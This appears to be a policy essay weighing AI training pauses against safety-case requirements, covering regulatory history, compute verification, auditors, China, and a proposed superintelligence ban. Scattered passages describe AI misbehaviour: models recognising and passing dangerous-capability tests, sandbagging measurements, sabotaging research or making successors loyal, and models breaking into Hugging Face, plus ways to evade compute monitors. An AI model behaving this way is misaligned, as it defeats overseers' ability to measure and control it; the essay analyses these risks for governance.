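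Under Jones's valuation, a one-year delay that leaves people about 7% poorer is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1.2 percentage points (the loss divided by 6). If advanced AI would have halved the death rate, the delay also lowers each person's chance of survival by half a percentage point, so the threshold rises to about 1.7 points. In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause with safety research lowers the risk by far more than that, though customers may also lose services. A late pause in which nobody learns anything raises the risk, so it would not be worth accepting even if it caused no economic loss.

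Jones's original model has no safety research and no option to wait, though he notes that it may be best to delay using AI for as long as the risk can still be lowered. An online post, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, added a choice of how long to pause. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, its author found that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

The model also treats everyone as equally rich. People on low incomes gain more from growth, and Jones expects them to be more willing to take risks for it. Rich countries might therefore choose a longer pause than poor countries would want.

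In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) valued avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. In most of the paper's scenarios, that value justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations. This is a good argument for funding safety research and assessors, whichever policy a government chooses.

### Drug approval after 1962

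Drug regulation resembles a safety-case requirement because a company must satisfy a regulator before selling each product. Before 1962, a US company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to refuse. In 1962 Congress also required proof that the drug worked as claimed, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over tests on people.

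Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose active compound had not been sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962, using prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed to predict the number of new drugs. The model forecast about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

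Patients lost an estimated $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition. Under pessimistic assumptions about the old drugs, patients saved $100 million to $150 million a year by not buying ineffective ones, though Peltzman thought the true saving was less than half that. The overall effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

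Peltzman also concluded that the results would have been much the same if the government had set an arbitrary quota on new drugs. By that account, the case-by-case test had acted as a partial moratorium, keeping out good and bad drugs alike. Peltzman's data leave some room for doubt. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, Peltzman classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 as ineffective or as having a cheaper alternative for some use. For 1964 to 1970 the figure was 9 of 94, about half the earlier rate. Peltzman did not rely on this improvement because such a difference would arise by chance about one time in fifteen.

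In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything the model could not explain. Companies might have run short of promising ideas after the discoveries of the 1950s. Advances in pharmacology had made safety tests more sophisticated and expensive. Doctors and companies had also become more cautious after thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe.

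Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, because British drug companies were similar but worked under very different rules. According to figures Peltzman quotes, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. This is a 54% fall relative to Britain, while Peltzman's model gives a 66% shortfall for the later years. The effect was probably large by either estimate, and Peltzman thought the British comparison understated it, because British companies also dropped drugs that they could not afford to get through the American system.

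New drugs also became more likely to fail. Grabowski and colleagues cite estimates that one in three drugs tested on people reached the market in the 1950s, but fewer than one in ten by the 1970s. The cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million in the decade after 1962. Regulation was only one possible cause, but similar risks and costs could deter AI investors if assessors often refused safety cases after companies had spent their money.

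Peltzman's estimate of 5% to 10% leaves out drug safety. In a separate analysis, he found that counting unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the loss bigger. Thalidomide helped the 1962 law pass, but the FDA had kept it off the US market under the old rules. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believe that the new rules would not have kept the drug out.

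A regulator can withdraw a harmful drug after some patients have suffered, but a safety-case requirement for AI is mainly meant to prevent a catastrophe that nobody could reverse. Eight years of data on ordinary drugs cannot show how much preventing such a catastrophe is worth.

*Peltzman Revisited* reports that easier rules for generic drugs after 2017 brought more manufacturers into the market and lowered prices. It also says the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The vaccine approvals show that a case-by-case regulator can move much faster when delay is harmful. An AI assessor could do the same only if it had fast, reliable tests.

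### Nuclear power, crops and viruses

Nuclear licensing is also a case-by-case test, but in the United States it nearly stopped. No US reactor whose construction began after 1978 started operating until 2023. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s.

Electricity demand also grew more slowly than planners expected, and high interest rates made large projects more expensive, so the difference does not measure the effect of regulation alone. It also leaves out the accidents that strict rules may have prevented and the deaths from coal smoke that more reactors could have avoided. Lax regulation can damage an industry too. Ritchie and colleagues note that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 permanently damaged public trust in nuclear power.

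Some supporters of an AI pause are reassured by the example of nuclear power, because the rest of the economy kept growing while it stalled. Barnett would answer that advanced AI, unlike nuclear power, has no substitute, since other fuels could also generate electricity.

The European Union at first assessed genetically modified crops case by case, but its policy turned into a ban. It approved no new crops from late 1998 until 2004, because several governments refused to support approvals until stricter rules were in place. Applicants could still submit evidence, but they could not get permission even if the evidence was good.

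Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that European farmers would earn €443 million to €929 million more a year if they grew genetically modified maize, cotton, soya, oilseed rape and sugar beet wherever those crops offered an advantage. The figure covers the restrictions that remained after the pause, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of the pause itself. It leaves out any environmental harm the restrictions prevented and their value to shoppers who did not want to eat such food. It also leaves out research that companies abandoned.

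In October 2014 the US government imposed a narrow moratorium on gain-of-function research. It stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. The pause halted 21 projects, including some work on vaccines and seasonal flu, though officials later allowed ten of them to resume. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began reviewing risky proposals individually. The "regulatory pause" from the 2023 debate about AI would follow the same sequence, with a halt that lasts until an agency is ready to judge each case.

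Nearly half of the halted projects turned out to be acceptable, and officials needed a case-by-case review to identify them, which shows how easily a broad ban can stop protective work. The AI Futures Project's stopgap would have the same problem with safety research that needs compute. A count of projects does not measure the value of the lost research, however, or the main benefit of the pause, which is the chance that it prevented a laboratory accident.

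### What frontier rules cost developers

Estimates for AI rules are rougher than those for drugs. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and €3,000 to €7,500 of verification, or between 5% and 9% of the system's cost in total. The Commission wanted the law to pass, and its estimates covered uses such as screening job applicants, not the training of frontier models.

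Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments can prepare to regulate frontier AI at negligible cost to companies. Their proposals, which taxpayers would mostly fund, include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and government capacity to test models before release. Winter and Bullock oppose moratoria and strict precautionary rules for now because these may stifle useful innovation. Their claim about costs is a judgement they have not tested with measurements, and it would not apply to a rule that made every frontier model wait for approval.

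Ritchie and colleagues favour binding rules on safety, cybersecurity and transparency for the most advanced developers. They think this need not stifle innovation if the rules build on what many companies already do. That is plausible for security and reporting, but less so for a strict safety case, because companies' existing safety frameworks fall far short of one.

Writing safety cases would be a small expense for a frontier company. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for chips and data centres at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, or almost $110 million a day. If its safety cases needed 200 specialists at $500,000 a year each, they would cost $100 million a year, less than the company spends on compute in a day.

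If an assessor took a month to decide, the company would spend over $3 billion on compute while it waited. Much of that compute would still be useful, because the company could use the chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. But a delay of a few days could cost it more than it would spend on preparing safety cases in a year, so an assessor that wanted to protect innovation would do better to hire more reviewers than to ask for shorter documents.

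Employing the same 200 specialists would use half of a start-up's $200 million budget. Ritchie and colleagues suggest a threshold that would exempt most such firms. The rules could apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or only to those within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The second threshold would rise as the largest training runs grew, so small firms could stay below it for years. But as algorithms improved, exempt models would eventually become as capable as those the rules first covered.

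## Enforcement, foreign rivals and abuse of power

Either policy works only if someone can check that developers comply. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, warned that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier AI deliberately. The two policies need different tools, because inspectors can check a moratorium by measuring compute but have no instrument for measuring the risk that a safety case must assess.

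### What inspectors have to check

Compute is convenient to inspect. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can measure it, for instance in operations per second, and only a few companies have enough for frontier work. Inspectors would still have to confirm that a company's known chips are doing what it reports and that it has no others. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, an article for the AI Futures Project, that a company could evade almost any rule by misreporting what its known chips are doing or by moving forbidden work to hidden ones.

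A safety-case requirement needs these checks too. If the assessor refuses to let the hypothetical company Corvane train a model, somebody has to make sure that Corvane doesn't train it anyway. If the assessor accepts the safety case because Corvane monitors its model, the monitoring needs checking as well, since the company could switch it off on chips the assessor can't see. A safety-case requirement therefore involves most of the work of enforcing a moratorium, plus the work of judging risk.

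Compute use is easier to check when the rule allows no training at all. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes between checking that chips only run permitted existing models and checking that training stays within agreed limits. Inspectors could do the first by repeating a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. Lui considers the second arguably more demanding, but it would let some training continue. A ban on only the largest training runs and a safety-case requirement both need the second kind of check. If a total ban on training also covered a company's own research, inspectors would still have to know who was using a model, because a model does much the same computation for a customer as for an engineer at the company.

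Sensors outside the chips could provide some of the evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that a GPU, the usual type of AI chip, draws during permitted work, and used the recording to detect any other work. The method caught nearly all prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on all of Corvane's 200,000 chips would produce about 23,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for large groups of chips raising the alarm together. They would also need the original recording to contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign that something was wrong.

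Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that an international pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks that, without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its GPUs for a time. Within the United States, it expects auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, to be enough.

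### Compute records, auditors and whistleblowers

| Check | Use under a moratorium | Use under a safety-case requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute records | Show whether a training run breaks the limit | Show whether a developer without approval has stopped | Hidden chips and mislabelled work |
| Embedded auditors | Confirm that the records match the work | Judge whether safeguards work in practice | Dependence on the company they audit |
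| Whistleblowers | Report a secret training run | Report hidden incidents or misleading evidence | Staff may not know, or may disagree about what is unsafe |

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how compute records might work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how much computing time it took. Staff and AI classifiers would sort each job by whether it helped improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the result. In the paper's example of a company that has not slowed down, 64% of compute goes to capability research and 19% to customers.

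Dean and Larsen do not think this basic system is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. A company could use somebody else's chips or classify capability research as something else. Its executives could lie, or its staff could hide work from them. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures.

If that means 6% of total compute, Corvane could use 12,000 of its 200,000 chips without the auditors noticing. Those chips would pass the earlier example's limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run in a little over five months, but they would need about four years to complete the 10²⁷-operation run Corvane had planned. An audit this accurate would therefore make the largest runs very slow, but it could miss a smaller violation.

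Embedded auditors, who have roughly the same access as employees, can find information that compute records lack. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

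Karpf doubts that such auditors can remain independent. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that an auditor with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. Karpf prefers to compare the auditors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Karpf also quotes a critic who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

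Auditors can depend on a company for resources as well. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 in AI credits paid for by OpenAI, the company under investigation. This does not mean that METR softened its findings, but an assessor with its own budget would not have needed the credits. A legal right of access, public funding and a waiting period before auditors may join a company they have audited would meet many of these objections.

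Whistleblowers are most useful against large, deliberate violations. Many employees would probably have to know about a secret training run on thousands of chips, and any of them could report it. Far fewer could tell that a safety case was too optimistic, and they might honestly disagree with one another. If AI agents take over most research, fewer people will know what a company is doing. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could help with audits, since wiping their memories afterwards would protect the company's secrets. Inspectors would then need to be able to trust the AI auditors.

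Outsiders can verify little without this kind of access. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. If a safety-case requirement relied on published evidence, assessors would mostly have to trust the developer.

### Whether a domestic halt would hand the lead to China

US inspectors cannot enforce a halt in China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must be stopped from building AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

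The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. If American development stopped, they would have less to copy.

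Together, these estimates imply that China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the American pace during a halt. If the United States leads by six months and China moves at half the American pace, a six-month halt would cut the lead to three months. If China could keep up the full American pace on its own, the same halt would eliminate the lead.

The one-year estimate is a judgement, and the true figure could be shorter. American companies would keep selling their existing models during a halt, so Chinese companies could continue to distil them. They might also steal unreleased work. On the other hand, the risk of theft weakens the case for racing. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign state, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If companies used a pause to improve their security,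 the United States could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most.

The pause would have to cover research as well as training to have this effect. Lifland warns that if companies only delay training runs, they will accumulate better algorithms they have not yet used. These could cause a sudden jump when training resumes, much like a compute overhang, and foreign rivals could steal them in the meantime.

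On these estimates, a halt of a few months would probably not give China the lead, but one of much more than a year probably would. If a moratorium has an end date, how much of the lead is lost is fairly predictable. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, worries that a safety-case requirement could hold companies back for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. A government could relax the standard as China caught up, but companies would then get permission because a rival was close, even if their models were no safer.

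A year may also be too short to make AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this would fall far short of an agreement to slow down.

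### Research in laxer places

Nora Belrose, a participant in the 2023 online debate about pausing AI, argued that a realistic pause would cover only some countries and would push research into places with looser rules. Illegal labs in the pausing countries would rent computing power abroad. The researchers least concerned about safety would join foreign labs, often working remotely. Other governments would encourage AI investment while they had a chance to get ahead. Belrose also expected progress abroad to set a deadline for ending the pause.

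No country has halted frontier development since then, so nobody has tested this prediction directly. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year supports the part about a deadline. But the concentration of compute makes a mass move abroad less likely. A researcher who joins a lab in a laxer country cannot bring the chips needed for frontier training, and only a few companies have enough of them. Renting chips abroad is a more serious loophole, but a government could narrow it by making its own companies report the foreign compute they use. The countries outside the pause would also have fewer new American models to learn from. Belrose had allowed for somewhat slower progress there, and the AI Futures Project's figures imply a larger slowdown.

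Belrose also argued that a pause would harm safety research, since researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align "pretty well". This objection is weaker now, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were clearly not behaving as OpenAI wanted. Researchers would have serious misbehaviour to study if a pause began today.

### Anthropic's training delay

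Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to work such as alignment. Customers could still use its existing models.

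The delay works like a safety-case requirement in which the developer is its own assessor. Anthropic set the standard, decided that it had fallen short, and will decide whether it has met the standard by January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland's modelling gave a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so it can keep finding improvements to use when training begins.

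Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it would not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that observing this wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They estimated that a 60-day wait, the low end of the range that Amodei wants in law, would delay it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

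In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to superintelligence with driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 km/h when it needs to stop the car.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public, although many things can move a new share in one day. The delay may also influence other companies. Westover argues that a costly pause now is more convincing than a promise to stop later. Competitors would still want proof. Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that audited compute records could provide it, in the blog post introducing their plan for such records. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of compute used for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion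 in AI capabilities by a year. By comparison, Anthropic's delay is mainly useful as a signal.

### Pressure on assessors and favouritism

A halt that applies to every frontier developer leaves officials little room to favour or punish any one of them. Legislators could still add exceptions, such as the one Maine's governor wanted, but competitors would see them and could object.

A safety-case requirement depends more on judgement than a blanket moratorium does. Westover expects assessors to make contested decisions without settled principles and under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover also expects companies to continue dangerous development with official approval. This could be worse than having no rule if the approval persuaded legislators that they had dealt with the problem.

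Governments can misuse the same uncertainty. Corvane's three assessors gave very different estimates of its monthly risk. A government could appoint more assessors like the most pessimistic one if it wanted to stop Corvane, or more like the most optimistic one if it wanted to help. Every assessor could be honest, so Corvane would have trouble proving unfair treatment.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, internal use and releases through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements given the current state of risk assessment, but supports giving the government this power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest.

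### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, now the Department of War, shows why critics worry about political misuse. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the later court opinion. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and the department soon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

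In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found ample support for the department's conclusion. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco had found a parallel designation unlawful in August. The two courts applied different laws. According to 杨's Chinese news report, *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, the law in the San Francisco case covers only opponents who might deliberately sabotage or infiltrate government systems, while the law in the Washington case requires no bad motive. The government normally uses such designations against companies from countries it considers adversaries.

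Only a week passed between Hegseth's demand and the formal finding of risk, so critics can reasonably suspect that the finding was meant to punish Anthropic for refusing. The technology trade association CCIA objects in its article *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, supported Anthropic in court.

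The designation differs from a safety ruling in its scope and in the risk being judged. It restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, but Anthropic could still train new models and sell them to other customers. The legal question was whether Claude created a national-security risk inside the department's systems, whereas an assessor judging a safety case would ask whether a model was likely to cause a catastrophe, and would apply the same limit to every developer. The appeals court's decision also makes it hard to treat the designation as a proven abuse.

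But the power to refuse a safety case would be much greater than the power to stop buying a product. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, whereas a ban on training could end its frontier business. The US government's restrictions on particular Anthropic and OpenAI models earlier in the year are a closer parallel, since they held back the models themselves under few published rules.

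The courts might not correct an unfair refusal in time. The D.C. Circuit ruled nearly seven months after Hegseth's determination, and a company barred from training for that long could fall well behind its competitors even if it won. Legislators could reduce this danger by defining catastrophic risk narrowly, requiring assessors to publish their reasons, and letting a second panel review a refusal within weeks. Officials would still have to use their judgement, but it would be much harder for them to present a contract dispute as a safety finding.

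## Laws and proposals that combine a pause with a safety test

A law can combine a pause with a safety test in several ways. It can make test results trigger a pause, or keep a pause in place until officials are ready to judge safety cases. It can also apply stricter rules to larger training runs, or permanently ban the most dangerous systems and license the rest. Published proposals cover all four, but no AI safety law now in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model.

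### Pauses triggered by test results

A conditional pause begins only when a stated event occurs, such as a test showing that a model can do something dangerous. Anthropic included one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, and OpenAI included one in its Preparedness Framework, published that December. Both policies sorted models by level of danger and set safeguards for each level. If a model reached a level before the company had the required safeguards, the company was supposed to withhold the model or stop developing it.

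Such a policy works only if the tests come often enough. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the warning signs to appear while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly missed the warning signs in one test would then be tested again before it became dangerous, if Anthropic had estimated that margin correctly.

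Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, favoured a conditional pause during the 2023 online debate about pausing AI. One advantage is that people who disagree about the danger can support the same rule, because someone who expects AI to remain harmless for decades expects the pause never to start.

Critics object that these policies presume development will continue, so weak tests favour the developer. Suppose the hypothetical company Corvane thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Its test catches 70% of the models that could, and never gives a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 3.2%:

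(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 0.032

A conditional pause would let Corvane continue because the test found nothing, but a safety-case requirement with a limit of 1% would stop it until it had better evidence. The difference matters more if models can recognise tests, since a dangerous model might then pass nearly every time.

A company can also change a voluntary policy, an option that a law would remove. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the commitment to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards fell short. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes pledges to pause from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and presents the senator's bill as a way to enforce them.

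### Rules tiered by compute

A government can apply several rules at once by setting more than one compute threshold. The 2023 paper *Taking control* proposes such a system, in which most AI development would continue freely. Developers of powerful systems would need affirmative evidence that a planned model would keep the risk of extinction acceptably low. A global cap would prohibit the largest training runs except at a single secure laboratory under international control.

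The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has a similar structure. Existing laws and other proposals put their thresholds much higher.

| Training compute | Rule that starts there |
|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Approval and monitoring under the draft treaty |
| 10²⁴ operations | Ban under the draft treaty |
| 10²⁵ operations | Pause under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; presumption of "systemic risk" in EU law; Anthropic's proposed federal rules |
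| 10²⁶ operations | Disclosure laws in California and New York |

Corvane's planned run of 10²⁷ operations is above every threshold in the table. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, is above the draft treaty's limit but below the American and European thresholds.

Tiers let assessors concentrate on the few projects that could be most dangerous. They also give a developer with a good safety case a way to proceed, which a single ban does not. But tiers become outdated like any other compute limit. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today will need only 10²² in a little over four years. That would move it from the edge of the banned tier, past the monitored tier, into the free one. Unless a legislature also banned research on better algorithms, as the draft treaty would, it would have to keep lowering the thresholds or add a rule based on what a model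 can do.

### A pause first and safety cases later

The AI Futures Project would change the rules over time. It lists four options and would generally start with the simplest, moving towards rules that are better if officials run them well but harder to run:

1. A temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute for outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research.
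3. A limit on which models companies may use to automate AI research.
4. A risk ceiling that outside assessors apply using safety cases.

The group recommends choosing the second or third option, but not both. It would consider skipping the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away. It thinks the government could start pacing companies now with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

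Under the second option, officials would measure how capable the companies' models were becoming, including models used only internally, and adjust the compute shares if progress was too fast or too slow. A company might try to keep its allowance by making its models do badly on the measurements. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for instance by training the models on AI research tasks to see whether hidden abilities emerged.

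A company could abuse the safety share by labelling ordinary research as safety research. To discourage this, the group would make companies publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies might keep their production code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5%, let auditors approve keeping some material secret, and raise the share towards 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much progress in capabilities.

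Under the third option, companies could train and sell new models, but could use a model in AI research only if it had finished training at least a set time earlier, perhaps nine months. Suppose Corvane finishes a new model every three months. It could sell its January model in January, but its researchers could not use it until October. By then Corvane would have finished three newer models, in April, July and October, and its researchers could not yet use any of them.

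This delay would stop Corvane from using each model immediately to build the next. It would also postpone any chance for a model to sabotage AI research or train its successor to be loyal to it. The public would see each model before it began to speed up research, the reverse of the usual order. The rule slows development most when AI research is accelerating fastest, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to oppose it.

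Auditors enforcing the third option would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. They would count debugging Corvane's training software, for example, but not debugging a customer's website. Exceptions for safety research would be desirable, but they would make the rule more complicated and easier to evade.

The intermediate rules make this sequence more practical than moving directly from a pause to safety cases. If the pause became too expensive before assessors were ready, the government could let some training resume under a compute limit instead of choosing between an indefinite ban and no rule. Auditors would also learn how AI companies work before having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But the sequence has no fixed timetable, so an official who liked the simpler rules could leave them in place for years.

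### A permanent ban above a licensing system

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI temporarily, and then replace the pause with a licensing system run by a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and published its text on 23 September.

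Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. With the chips in the Corvane example, a final run of that size would take about 4.6 million chip-hours and cost around $12 million at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. Many start-ups could afford that, so the pause would cover more developers than it may seem.

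The pause would start at once. Stan, citing the sponsors' summary of the bill, says the pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model publicly. A regulator could demand a safety case at either point, although the reported terms do not set a numerical limit on risk.

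Corvane could not start its run on the day the Act became law. It would have to wait until the department was ready, then apply for a charter and submit its plan. If it later received approval, it could release the model. But the Act differs most from a pure safety-case requirement in that no charter would allow Corvane to build a superintelligence, however strong its evidence of safety.

The condition for ending the pause is simpler than the one in Sanders's data-centre bill, which would require new laws on jobs, electricity prices and other matters. It still sets no end date. Creating a Cabinet department means finding a secretary the Senate will confirm, hiring experts whom AI companies pay far more, and writing rules that companies may challenge in court. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. The pause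 could also end as planned with nothing learned about safety, because the department could be ready to regulate without evidence that anyone can build advanced AI safely.

### Whether existing models would be illegal

The summary Sanders and Casar published in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence in two ways. The first was an AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The second was a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

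The bill's text is narrower on the first point. According to Stan, a system must outperform humans in most domains or tasks to meet its definition. This matters because a model as good as a person at many jobs would have met the earlier definition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI roughly as capable as people.

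Even the narrower definition leaves open which humans to compare a model with and which tasks to test it on. Suppose the department tests Corvane's model on 100 tasks, and the model beats an average adult on 80 but the best specialists on only 30. It is an illegal superintelligence if the standard is the average adult, but far from one if the standard is the best specialists. The choice of tasks also matters, because models do much better on exam questions than on long, untidy projects such as Epoch AI's own work.

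Current models probably do not meet the second definition, since METR's review suggested that they could not even sustain a large rogue deployment against a company determined to stop it. But that evidence may soon be out of date, and directly testing whether a model could take over the world would be unsafe.

The bill's list of six warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", is a bigger problem for existing models. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment includes use inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, examines the list closely.

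The first is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and development. Roll Call reports that others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Reason magazine also lists getting around restrictions and hacking into computers.

Existing models already do some of these things. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The Hugging Face break-in supports the claim about hacking. On automated research, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the company's use of AI.

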